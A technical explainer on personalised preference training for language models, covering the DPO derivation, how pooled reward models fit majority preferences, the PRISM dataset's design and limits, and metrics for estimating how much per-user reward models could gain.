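# Personalised Preference Optimisation: the PRISM Dataset, Per-User Reward Models and Variants of DPO

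## Preference training and its assumption that users agree

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it first on a huge body of text, then usually on examples of good answers, and finally on people's judgements of the answers it produces, a stage called preference training. Standard preference training pools the judgements of many people and produces one model for everybody. Personalised preference optimisation is a family of methods that also use the record of who gave each judgement, so two people who type the same prompt can get different answers, each closer to what that person likes.

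The standard method stops accounting for individual users at one step in its mathematics, and the personalised methods mostly work by changing that step. This section therefore explains the mathematics first.

### Preference pairs and reward models

Preference training uses preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt $x$ and two responses, the one a person preferred, $y_w$ (the winner), and the other, $y_l$ (the loser). Developers like this kind of feedback because comparing two answers is usually easier than writing a good one.

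A pair says which response won, but nothing about how good either was. To get from pairs to a score, developers train a reward model, a network that gives a response a number $r(x,y)$ predicting how much people will like it. They need some assumption about how scores turn into choices, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952:

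$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the chance that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the two rewards are equal, the chance is 50%. If the reward for $y_1$ is higher by 1, the chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, the chance is 95%. Because only the difference between the rewards matters, adding 100 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of the predictions, a property that DPO, described below, depends on.

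To fit the reward model, developers typically take a copy of the language model, add a final layer that outputs a single number, and adjust the weights until the choices people actually made come out as likely as possible. That means minimising

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the pairs in the dataset.

### From the reward to the DPO loss

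The next job is to make the language model produce responses with high reward. Let $\pi(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model in training gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ the same probability for the reference model, normally the model as it stood before preference training. The standard objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

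The second term penalises the new model for moving away from the reference model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the responses the new model gives. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as their behaviour diverges, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model would produce strange responses on which the reward model is unreliable, or repeat a single high-scoring answer.

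For some years, developers trained models on human preferences with reinforcement learning, repeatedly sampling responses, scoring them and adjusting the model's weights. The full pipeline, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), takes a lot of compute and is often unstable. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that uses a short piece of algebra to avoid both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning.

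Start by solving the objective exactly, for one prompt at a time. Dividing it by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - r/\beta$. Up to a constant, that quantity is itself a KL divergence, between $\pi$ and the distribution

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

A KL divergence is smallest when its two distributions coincide, so the optimal policy is $\pi^*$. This policy reweights the reference model's probabilities in favour of responses with high reward. The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one.

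Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, since it is a sum over every possible response. But the equation also runs backwards. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The troublesome term, $\log Z(x)$, depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both responses in a pair, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between their rewards. It cancels. Put what remains into the reward model's loss, with the model in training in place of $\pi^*$, and the result is the DPO loss:

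$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)\big], \qquad \hat r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Each training step raises the probability of the winning response and lowers that of the losing one. The step is larger for pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round, and Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting. The quantity $\hat r = \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ acts as an implicit reward, so a DPO model can also serve as a reward model. Of two responses, it gives the higher score to the one whose probability training has raised by a larger factor.

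### The missing user

The DPO loss contains a prompt and two responses. It has no symbol for the person who chose between them. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, spell out what this omission amounts to. If $u$ stands for a user, standard preference training assumes that for every $u$

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, u) = P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$$

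Preference uniformity is the assumption that the probability of choosing one response over another doesn't depend on who is choosing. It still allows people to disagree, because the Bradley-Terry model describes probabilities and can fit a 70–30 split on a pair of responses. Under uniformity, that split means that each person would pick the first response with probability 0.7.

The assumption that users agree comes from using the Bradley-Terry model with a single shared reward, so moving from RLHF to DPO does not remove it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that DPO replaces the explicit reward model with an implicit one and leaves open whose preferences count. Missing data does not always explain the assumption, since Li and colleagues note that developers often have an identifier for each annotator but don't use it. They also grant that assuming uniform preferences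 may be reasonable when the aim is to find preferences that people share, such as those about factual accuracy or safety. The assumption is much harder to defend for matters of style.

When people disagree about a pair of responses, a pooled reward model learns the fraction who prefer each one. Suppose $n$ people judge the same pair and $k$ of them prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$. If $s$ is the reward of $y_1$ minus the reward of $y_2$, this pair adds $-k \log \sigma(s) - (n-k)\log \sigma(-s)$ to the loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\sigma(s) = k/n$, where $\sigma(s)$ is the model's predicted probability that a person prefers $y_1$.

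Now suppose 70% of users always prefer the longer of two answers and 30% always prefer the shorter. The pooled estimate that a user will prefer the longer answer is 0.7, which corresponds to a reward gap of $\ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$. The true probability is 1 for the majority and 0 for the minority, so the estimate is off by 0.3 for the majority and 0.7 for the minority. *PEBS* (2026), a paper on adjusting reward models for individual raters, describes this as a general problem with naive pooling, which fits an average rater who corresponds to no actual one.

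The lopsidedness is general. With a majority making up a share $q$ of users, the pooled probability is the weighted average $q\,p_{\text{maj}} + (1-q)\,p_{\text{min}}$. Subtracting each group's own probability leaves

$$\text{minority error} = q\,|p_{\text{maj}} - p_{\text{min}}|, \qquad \text{majority error} = (1-q)\,|p_{\text{maj}} - p_{\text{min}}|$$

So the errors are inversely proportional to the sizes of the groups, however much the groups disagree. If the majority grows to 90%, the minority's error in the length example rises to 0.9 and the majority's falls to 0.1.

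The vote-share result assumes that a reward model can set the gap for each pair independently. Real reward models can't, because they give each answer to a prompt a single score. Suppose the same 70–30 population compares a short, a medium and a long answer to one prompt. The longer answer gets 70% of the votes in every pairing, so each gap should be about 0.85. But the gap between long and short must equal the sum of the other two, about 1.7, so no set of rewards fits all three votes. If each pairing comes up equally often, the best compromise predicts 64% for neighbouring lengths and 76% for long against short. A single Bradley-Terry reward can therefore be wrong even as a description of the crowd. Most real datasets also have few pairs that several people judged, so the network has to average over people across similar prompts, and the vote-share formula becomes an approximation.

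Li and colleagues describe the vote-share result as "majority voting". That is a little strong for the reward model, since a score gap of 0.85 still encodes the fact that 30% disagreed. The minority's preference is mostly lost one step later, when the language model trains on the reward. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the extreme case, in which 51% of people prefer one response and a model that maximises reward with no penalty gives that response every time. With the KL penalty, the formula for $\pi^*$ gives the probability of each response. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give the long answer and the short one. At $\beta = 1$ the tuned model gives the long answer 70% of the time, matching the vote. At $\beta = 0.5$ it does so 84% of the time, and at $\beta = 0.1$ more than 99.9%. If the reference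 model already favours one answer, the formula multiplies in that preference too. Xiao and colleagues show that the output matches the vote only when $\beta = 1$ and the reference model is indifferent between the responses, and they point out that no real language model meets the second condition.

Li and colleagues tested pooled DPO on a version of the length example. They took a public set of Reddit posts with pairs of summaries, kept the ten annotators who had judged the most pairs, and replaced their choices with artificial ones. Seven annotators now always preferred the longer summary and three the shorter. That gave about 23,300 training pairs, 29% of them from the minority. After pooled DPO on a model with six billion parameters, the implicit reward ranked new pairs correctly 75% of the time for the majority and 25% for the minority, for whom random guessing would have scored 50%.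 In theory the split should have been 100 to 0, because a reward that always favours length is always right for one group and always wrong for the other. Presumably the model had only partly learned the rule from contradictory labels. The experiment confirms the mechanism, but the researchers made the two groups disagree completely, so it doesn't show how much real users differ. Xiao and colleagues cite disagreement rates of 37% and 23% from two earlier preference-training projects, but such figures combine differences of taste with inconsistent judgements, and personalisation can only make use of the differences of taste.

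### Pluralistic alignment and where personalisation fits

Pluralistic alignment means building AI systems that serve people with differing values and preferences. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object that preference training treats human variation as noise when it is signal. They distinguish three things a pluralistic model might do.

A model might present the whole range of reasonable answers, which Sorensen and colleagues call Overton pluralism, after the political term for the span of views that the public finds acceptable. If someone asks whether it is wrong to eat meat, the model would describe the main positions that have some evidence behind them or that a good part of the population holds. This suits advice on contested questions, but it needs long answers, and someone has to decide which views count as reasonable. If they decide badly,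 the answers will give false balance.

Steerable pluralism is a model's ability to answer faithfully from a given perspective. The model receives a prompt and an attribute, such as a value, a school of thought or a culture, and its response must be consistent with that attribute. Somebody must choose which attributes to allow, and broad ones make stereotyped responses more likely.

In distributional pluralism, the model gives each answer as often as a target population would. If 60% of a country thinks eating meat is fine, the model gives that answer 60% of the time. Researchers need this to simulate a population or pilot a survey. For a general chatbot, it is unclear which population to match.

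These aims lead to different results in the length example if the model has to give each user a single answer, long or short. A distributional model gives long answers 70% of the time to everyone, so a random user gets the preferred length with probability $0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.58$. Always giving the long answer raises this to 0.70, but users who prefer short answers never get one. A model that can tell who is asking and steer its answer to that user's preference reaches 1.

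Personalisation is steerable pluralism in which the attribute is an individual person. Sorensen and colleagues list customisation among the main uses of steerable models, and a review, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), also classes personalisation as steerable pluralism. Modelling each person separately avoids having to guess their tastes from their nationality or age, but it leaves less data to learn from. A group may supply thousands of judgements, while Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, report that one user usually supplies between 5 and 15 pairs.

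The jump from 0.70 to 1 also overstates the benefit of personalisation, because it assumes that the prompt reveals nothing about the user, when it often reveals a good deal. People with different tastes tend to ask about different things, and a pooled model can learn that certain kinds of prompt go with certain kinds of preferred answer. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) raises this possibility about its own experiment, in which 530 people judged models trained on feedback that they and others had given two years earlier. They clearly preferred these models to the starting model, but identifying whose feedback was whose during training added only a little. The question for anyone thinking of building such a system is therefore how much identifying who gave each judgement would improve a model already trained on everybody's pooled judgements.

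## Collecting feedback that records who preferred what: the PRISM dataset

To find out, a developer needs data that records who made each judgement. Each preference pair $(x, y_w, y_l)$ gets a fourth entry, $u$, which Kirk and colleagues define in PRISM-X as a user identifier together with any text about that user, such as their age or occupation. Many well-known preference datasets lack this entry or contain very little information in it. The PRISM-X paper's examples include HH-RLHF, an early set of judgements about helpful and harmless answers, and the more recent ChatbotArena and WildChat, which collect conversations from members of the public.

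The identifier must stay the same across sessions, but it can be a random code, because training only uses it to group judgements by person. Each person must also supply several judgements. Someone who picks the shorter of two answers may like brevity or may have noticed a mistake in the longer one, and only more pairs, on other prompts, can distinguish these explanations. A written profile is less essential and is mainly useful for new users, because the system has little other information about them until they make some choices.

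PRISM has all of these. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes a study that began with a survey, followed by live conversations with language models. It ran between 22 November and 22 December 2023 with 1,500 people from Prolific, a website that pays volunteers to take part in research. Participants earned £9 an hour and took 70 minutes on average.

### The survey

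Participants gave their age, gender, education, employment, ethnicity, religion and country, and answered questions about their experience with language models. About 84% had used one, either directly or inside another product. They then wrote a short text telling an imaginary AI system how it should always behave, and another describing their own values and what mattered to them in life. A developer can paste the first text into a model's system prompt, the standing text that a model receives before a conversation begins, so PRISM also supports personalisation by prompting, without any training.

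PRISM also recorded preferences as numbers. Participants used sliders to rate how much they agreed that a language model should be factual, fluent, helpful, safe, creative, and so on. Most people wanted factual, fluent and helpful answers, with average scores between 86 and 89 out of 100. They agreed much less with each other about whether a model should reflect their own values, which had an average score of 54 and a standard deviation of 26.

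After each conversation, participants rated how much the same attributes had influenced their choice of response. Across participants, these ratings correlated only weakly with the survey answers, from 0.15 for factuality to 0.30 for safety. The weakness is partly statistical, because nearly everyone rated factuality close to 100 in the survey, which left little variation to correlate. But the correlation for values, where people did differ, was still only 0.26. Kirk and colleagues suggest several explanations, including that people struggle to state preferences in the abstract and that someone who cares about safety may never have had a conversation in which it came up. A questionnaire therefore seems a poor substitute for observing what people choose.

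### The conversations

Each participant had to hold six conversations, two of each type:

- **Unguided:** about anything at all.
- **Values guided:** about something important to the participant, such as work, religion, family or politics.
- **Controversy guided:** about something on which people in the participant's community or country would disagree.

The values and controversy conversations make up 61% of the total. Kirk and colleagues chose this mix to find prompts on which people's preferences would diverge. Disagreement is therefore probably higher in PRISM than in everyday use of general-purpose assistants, since people mostly use them for more ordinary requests.

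Participants began each conversation with a prompt in their own words. The interface sent it to four models, drawn at random from a pool of 21, and showed the responses side by side without naming the models. If a model failed or took longer than 30 seconds, the participant saw fewer than four responses. The participant rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the position as a score from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that participants would not anchor later ratings on earlier ones.

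The model with the highest score then continued the conversation, with exact ties broken at random. From the second turn onwards, it gave two replies to every message, and the participant rated both. The replies differed because the model picks each word partly at random, with the amount of randomness set by a parameter called temperature. Participants had to continue for at least one more turn and could go on for about ten. The average was 3.4 turns. At the end, they rated the attributes described above and wrote a few sentences about what had been good, bad or missing.

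The pool contained 12 commercial models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2, and nine that anyone could download, such as Llama 2. The researchers instructed all of them to keep answers to around 50 words, partly so that participants wouldn't lose patience and partly to stop length from influencing the ratings. Most models wrote more than that; the average response had 89 words, and a quarter had 128 or more. Despite the instruction, Kirk and colleagues found that longer responses scored higher. A hard cap on output kept responses fairly short, so PRISM provides little evidence about which users would like a full page of explanation.

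### Who took part

Of the 1,500 people who completed the survey, 1,396 went on to the conversations. Their 8,011 conversations contain 27,172 turns and 68,371 rated responses.

The researchers set up 33 recruitment studies. For the United Kingdom and the United States, Prolific could supply samples that matched a simplified census on age, gender and ethnicity, as long as each had at least 300 people. These samples ended up with 341 and 386 participants because cyberattacks on the website interrupted some people, who returned after others had filled their places. Nearly all of the other 31 studies covered a single country each. In these 31 studies, the researchers balanced men and women where they could and limited the number of places so that countries with many Prolific workers would not be overrepresented.

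PRISM's participants were born in 75 countries, but the sample is unevenly spread across them. About 42% were born in the United States or the United Kingdom, while 23 countries contributed one person each. About 65% of participants were white. Israelis made up 94% of the Middle Eastern group and South Africans 78% of the African group, so PRISM's results for Africa largely reflect South African participants.

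### Topics, rankings and the choice of sample

Kirk and colleagues used the data for three case studies. The first tested whether different people bring different subjects to a chatbot, which bears on the possibility, raised in PRISM-X, that a pooled model can guess a user's taste from the prompt. Software grouped 70% of the opening prompts into 22 topics, from abortion to recipes. The type of conversation strongly affected the topic, as intended, and demographics had a weaker effect. Older people asked more about elections and travel, for instance, and Americans raised abortion more often than people from almost every other region. But only 11% of the demographic effects were statistically significant at the 99% level, and demographics and conversation type together explained an average of 3% of the variation. That percentage tends to be low for any rare outcome, and most of the topics are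 rare. The subject of a prompt therefore reveals little about a person's age or religion. It might still reveal something about their taste in answers, which the case study did not measure.

The researchers ranked the 21 models by imagining a user who starts with one model and repeatedly considers another picked at random. The user switches with a probability equal to the share of the two models' head-to-head comparisons that the new model wins. A model's score is the fraction of time the user spends with it in the long run. Command, from the company Cohere, ranked first. GPT models did much worse than on ChatbotArena, perhaps because ChatbotArena's users ask more about coding and less about politics and religion. Style explained a little of the result. Refusals and phrases like "As an AI" lowered a response's score, while numbered lists and a closing question raised it.

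The ranking changed with the type of conversation and the participants sampled. Zephyr 7B, a small open model, did well in controversy conversations and badly in unguided ones, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. PaLM 2 dropped four places among American participants, Llama 2 7B dropped seven among those from Asia, and Mistral 7B gained seven among those from Africa. The regional shifts are uncertain because PRISM has only 60 participants from Asia and 118 from Africa, and a model could easily move several places by chance in samples that small. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 people at random, the samples barely separated the top ten models. The differences between types of conversation are based on far more data.

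In the last case study, the researchers simulated a group choosing its highest-rated model for everyone to use, then measured how well that model suited everyone. They varied the size and make-up of the group within the British and American samples. Smaller groups more often picked a worse model, and groups drawn from one part of the population tended to leave outsiders less satisfied. In the American sample, a group of 100 white people picked models that did better for the population as a whole than a representative group's choice did, but non-white people were worse off, which an average over everyone would have hidden.

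The most popular model in the American sample won only 45% of the opening turns in which it appeared, compared with the 25% expected by chance against three rivals. Kirk and colleagues conclude that no single model should be expected to satisfy everyone, which seems right, but the 45% doesn't measure how much people's tastes differ. Suppose everybody agreed about every response, and the best response came from one model on recipes and another on religion. Every model could still fall short of a majority, but personalisation would gain nothing.

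### From ratings to preference pairs

PRISM stores ratings, but DPO and Bradley-Terry reward models need preference pairs. The choices made in converting ratings to pairs affect both the number of pairs and what a model learns from them.

Kirk and colleagues illustrate their interface with a conversation that opens with a request for a one-line joke about artificial intelligence. GPT-4 Turbo answered with a pun about an AI going to school to improve its neural networks. Claude Instant's joke was about an AI assistant asking for arms and legs for Christmas. Luminous Supreme, from the German company Aleph Alpha, produced a line about kindergartens that doesn't quite work, and Command Nightly replied that it couldn't tell jokes because it had no emotions. GPT-4 Turbo's answer got the highest rating, but the published screenshots don't give the scores, so suppose they were 82, 78, 35 and 20,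 in that order.

A developer can pair each of the four responses with every other, or pair only the best response with each of the others. The table shows the result if the developer also drops pairs whose scores differ by less than five points.

| Winner | Loser | Gap | All pairs | Best against rest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Claude Instant | 4 | dropped | dropped |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Luminous | 47 | kept | kept |
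| GPT-4 Turbo | Command Nightly | 62 | kept | kept |
| Claude Instant | Luminous | 43 | kept | not used |
| Claude Instant | Command Nightly | 58 | kept | not used |
| Luminous | Command Nightly | 15 | kept | not used |

Comparing every pair of $n$ responses gives $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, while comparing only the best response with the rest gives $n-1$. Four responses give six pairs, but only three of the gaps between their scores are independent, and the other three follow by addition. The standard loss treats all six pairs as independent, so a prompt with four responses gets six times the weight of a prompt with two. Dividing each pair's weight by the number of pairs from its prompt fixes this. Keeping each conversation entirely in the training set or the test set also prevents the same response from appearing in both and inflating the test results.

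Using all pairs is the natural choice for a reward model, which has to rank poor answers as well as good ones. It is riskier for DPO, because in the table's last row, training would favour a joke that the user rated 35 out of 100. Best against rest favours only the response that the user rated highest among those shown.

PRISM contains some evidence about how small a score gap should count as a tie. In 44 cases, a participant rated the same text more than once because two or three models had given identical answers. The scores differed by 5.8 points on average, with a median of 1. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend treating gaps below some value between 5 and 10 as ties. Nearly all of these duplicates appeared together in one conversation, so the differences mostly reflect how precisely people can place a slider. Ratings of the same text a month apart would presumably differ more, so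 a threshold of 5 to 10 is on the low side if it is meant to allow for people's inconsistency.

Ties can still be used in training. When ranking the models, Kirk and colleagues counted each tie as a win for both sides. The equivalent in training is to include the pair twice, once with each response marked as preferred. By the vote-share formula, this 50–50 split drives the reward gap towards zero, so the model learns that this user likes the two responses equally.

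A fixed threshold also affects people unequally. One person may use the whole slider while another scores everything between 60 and 75, and a ten-point rule would discard most of the second person's pairs. Dividing each person's scores by their standard deviation before applying the threshold largely solves this problem. A rater's general tendency to score high or low needs no correction, because it cancels when one score is subtracted from another. Scores of exactly 50 are also worth checking, because they are unusually common in PRISM and the slider starts at 50.

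In the joke conversation, the user next asks for an explanation of the joke, and GPT-4 Turbo gives two that make the same point in slightly different words. If the user scores them 84 and 81, the turn produces no usable pair. This is typical of later turns, where both replies come from the model the user already liked best. Average scores rise after the opening turn, and the gap between the replies shrinks. Later turns, whose replies are the hardest to tell apart, account for 56% of the rated responses in PRISM. These ratings may still help a developer who wants to learn about small differences in wording.

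The opening turns contain about 30,000 responses, a little under four per turn. Before ties are removed, pairing the best response in each turn with each of the others gives about 22,000 pairs (16 per participant), and pairing all the responses within each turn gives roughly 42,000 (30 per participant). Using the later turns would add about 14 pairs per participant, most of them between responses with similar ratings.

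Some systems also use the ratings directly. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) trains a small reward model to choose among candidate responses for each user. Training starts with pairs and the Bradley-Terry loss, then switches to predicting the rating of a single response. A deployed system normally shows the user one answer and gets feedback only on that answer, so it has no pairs to learn from. This second stage requires ratings, which a dataset of only winners and losers would lack.

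### Limits of the data

Sixteen or even thirty pairs is little data for learning one person's preferences, particularly when the pairs cover six unrelated conversations, so any method trained on PRISM has to rely heavily on data from other users.

Borrowing is harder because participants wrote their own prompts and rarely wrote the same one. Kirk and colleagues found 273 groups of near-identical opening prompts, which average 3.8 prompts each and make up about 13% of all openings. Many are greetings, but some are useful, such as those from the 14 people, half of them religious, who asked whether God exists. Even when two people ask the same question, they usually see different answers, and only 40 prompt-response pairs in the dataset have ratings from more than one person. It is therefore hard to know whether two users who seem to want different things have different tastes or just asked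 different questions.

All participants were English-speaking Prolific workers, and about 99% of the text is in English. Participants also had reasons for their choices that an ordinary user might not share. The researchers can't rule out that some picked an offensive or eccentric model because it made the next few turns more entertaining.

The models date from 2023, and the weaker ones were poor even then. Command beat Flan-T5, an older Google model, in 91% of their comparisons. Pairs like that mainly teach a model what everyone already agrees on, which current models learned long ago. Licensing also limits commercial use of the preference pairs, because each contains two model responses, and their licence does not allow it, although the licence for the human-written text does.

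The responses people choose between may also express too narrow a range of values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose among four responses to each of 20 everyday prompts, and the researchers had curated three of the four to express different values. They used two scales from research on world values, one running from traditional and religious to secular, and the other from concern with economic and physical security to concern with self-expression. People in every country were spread widely across both. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts. In English, nearly all of the models were at the secular and self-expressive ends of the scales, which matched the preferences of only 41% of people. A language model classified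 the responses, with an accuracy of 80–91% on the curated ones, so the exact percentage is uncertain, but the clustering is too strong for such errors to explain.

A PRISM user who would have liked a religious answer to a question about grief can't show it if all four responses are secular. Zhang and colleagues tried four ways of steering a model towards each end of the two scales, including DPO, and all of them worked poorly with PRISM's original responses. All of them improved substantially when one model wrote the four candidates together, under an instruction to make them represent diverse values. A set of four responses included a traditional one 15% of the time with ordinary sampling and 60% of the time with the joint instruction. Asking one model for variety mattered more than having 21 models in the pool. PRISM's responses do vary in length, format and willingness to answer, so the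 dataset is better suited to learning those preferences than preferences about values.

### Other datasets with identifiable users

Zhang and colleagues built their own dataset, Community Alignment, with candidates written in this way. It has 233,319 comparisons from people in the same five countries, in several languages, and people explained their choice in words in 44% of cases. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of a prompt and its responses. PRISM most lacks this overlap, which lets a researcher hold the question and the answers fixed and see who chooses what. Many of the annotators also contributed several conversations, so researchers can use the data to model individuals as well as to compare groups. Community Alignment is probably the better starting point for a new project, but PRISM has the particular advantage of the follow-up with its own participants in PRISM-X.

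The TL;DR dataset has many more comparisons per person than PRISM and comes from far fewer people. The dataset, which OpenAI released in 2020, contains human comparisons of short summaries of Reddit posts, with a code for each worker. The ten workers whose pairs Li and colleagues used in the length experiment supplied about 2,300 each, around a hundred times as many as a PRISM participant. But the data covers a single task, and the workers, unlike PRISM's participants, followed shared instructions about what makes a good summary, which leaves less room for personal taste.

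Other researchers have simulated the users too. In P-SOUPS, a language model picks between responses according to an assigned preference, such as for answers that a child could follow or that suit an expert. PersonalLLM creates each simulated user by mixing existing reward models in different proportions, and then scores several models' answers to the same prompts. Simulated users can be run on as many shared prompts as a researcher likes, and their true preferences are known, so it is easy to check whether a method has recovered them. But they are far more consistent than people, and the designer chooses how much they differ. A method that fails on P-SOUPS or PersonalLLM probably has a bug or a basic flaw, but success on them doesn't guarantee that it can learn anything from thirty noisy choices by a real person.

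## Checking how much personalisation could gain

Before training a model, a developer can use the feedback to estimate how much personalisation could improve results. Personalisation can only help if users disagree with each other and each user is reasonably consistent. If everyone prefers the same answer, a pooled model can learn that preference. No model can learn much from a user whose choices are close to random.

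### What to measure

In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose measurements for checking how much personalisation could gain. Most of them require several users to have judged the same preference pairs.

A pair is contested if at least one user chose differently from the others. The share of contested pairs grows with the number of users, because one dissenter is enough. If each user independently disagrees with the common choice 10% of the time, 41% of pairs will be contested with five users and more than 99% with fifty. Dong and colleagues therefore also count highly contested pairs, on which at least 30% of users reject the majority's choice.

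A user's agreement with the majority vote is the share of their choices that match what most users chose. Someone at 95% has little to gain from personalisation. Dong and colleagues call anyone below 50% a minority user, since a coin toss would match that person's choices more often than the majority vote does. It is best to leave out the user's own vote when working out the majority, because including it inflates agreement. If five people chose at random between two responses, each would agree with a majority that includes their own vote 69% of the time.

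Self-consistency is how often a user makes the same choice when they see the same pair again. It limits how accurately any model can predict that user's choices. The room for personalisation is the gap between this limit and the accuracy of a pooled model.

### A worked example

Suppose users repeat their choices 80% of the time. The limit on accuracy is then higher than 80%, because a mismatch can come from a slip on either occasion. Let $e$ be the chance that a choice departs from the user's usual preference, and assume that slips are independent. The user makes the same choice twice if neither choice is a slip or if both are:

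$$(1-e)^2 + e^2 = 0.8 \quad\Rightarrow\quad e = \frac{1-\sqrt{2 \times 0.8 - 1}}{2} \approx 0.11$$

A model that captured this user's preferences perfectly would still fail to predict the slips, so no model can exceed about 89% accuracy. If a pooled model reaches 65%, personalisation could add at most about 24 points.

This figure is optimistic because the calculation spreads slips evenly over all pairs, and people presumably slip more often when two answers are close. At the other extreme, a user might have a fixed preference on 60% of pairs and pick at random on the remaining 40%. That user also repeats 80% of choices, but the best possible model scores 80%, which leaves only 15 points of room for improvement. The estimate can also be too high because a user who remembers their earlier answer may repeat a slip and so look more consistent than they are.

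Some of the gap may also have nothing to do with differences between users. A pooled model can score 65% because users disagree, or because it is too small or had too little data to learn what they agree on. The majority vote helps to separate these causes, since no model that ignores the user can do better on average than predicting the majority's choice on every pair. If that choice matches users' own choices 80% of the time, only 9 of the 24 points come from disagreement between users. The other 15 come from a weak pooled model, and more data or a better base model could recover them without any record of who chose what. A personalised model might recover some of them too, and its developer could easily mistake this for a benefit of personalisation. Personalised models should therefore be compared with the strongest pooled model available.

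### Disagreement in three datasets

Dong and colleagues made these measurements on P-SOUPS and PersonalLLM, which have simulated users, and on the TL;DR summaries, which real people judged. The six P-SOUPS users have opposing preferences about expertise, informativeness and style. For PersonalLLM, they treated eight existing reward models as users, and for TL;DR, they used the five workers who had judged the most pairs.

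| | P-SOUPS | TL;DR | PersonalLLM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Users | 6 simulated | 5 people | 8 simulated |
| Contested pairs | 100% | 49% | 87% |
| Highly contested pairs | 98% | 27% | 16% |
| Agreement with majority vote | 51–59% | 81–87% | 33–93% |
| Self-consistency | perfect | unknown | perfect |

In P-SOUPS, the majority's choice predicts no user's preference much better than chance, because the designers built the users to disagree. In PersonalLLM, many pairs are contested, but usually only one or two of the eight users dissent. Still, one of the eight agrees with the majority only 33% of the time.

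The TL;DR workers mostly agree, and it is unclear how much of their disagreement is a matter of taste. Imagine five people with identical tastes who pick at random on the same 40% of pairs, like the user in the example above. They would contest about 38% of pairs, 25% would be highly contested, and each person would agree with the majority about 88% of the time. The TL;DR figures are not far from these, so inconsistency could account for much of the disagreement. Settling this would require the same people to judge the same pairs more than once. Dong and colleagues think human consistency probably doesn't exceed 90%, citing the reliability scores that psychologists look for in questionnaires, but those scores don't measure how often people repeat a choice.

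### Eight methods compared

Dong and colleagues then compared eight ways of predicting users' choices, mostly built on Llama 2 with seven billion parameters. Two of them ignore which user is choosing. The table gives the average accuracy with the largest training sets, which ranged from 35,000 pairs for TL;DR to 100,000 for PersonalLLM.

| Method | P-SOUPS | TL;DR | PersonalLLM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
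| Existing reward model, no further training | 51% | 65% | 62% |
| Pooled reward model | 49% | 64% | 74% |
| Language model shown three of the user's past choices | 48% | 49% | 51% |
| User identifier added to the prompt | 50% | 61% | 72% |
| Separate reward model for each user | 80% | 62% | 86% |
| Variational preference learning (infers a user's tastes from their choices) | 62% | 64% | 74% |
| Group preference optimisation (trained to predict from a few examples) | 51% | 59% | 81% |
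| Shared reward model with user embeddings | 86% | 68% | 88% |

The shared model with user embeddings, designed by Li and colleagues, did best on all three datasets. It beat the pooled model by 37 points on P-SOUPS, 14 on PersonalLLM and 4 on TL;DR. Dong and colleagues conclude that personalisation helps more on datasets where there is more room for improvement. This is plausible, but three datasets are few and P-SOUPS was bound to show a large gain.

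However, their definition of room doesn't fully explain the pattern. Simulated users are perfectly consistent, so the limit on accuracy is 100% and the room on PersonalLLM is 26 points. If the limit for the TL;DR workers is 90%, the room there is also 26 points, yet personalisation gained much less. Agreement with the majority explains the difference. On TL;DR, always predicting the majority's choice would be right 81–87% of the time, which is only 3–9 points below the 90% limit and leaves personalisation little to gain. The pooled model was at least 17 points less accurate than this majority baseline, so its main problem was that it hadn't learned what the workers had in common.

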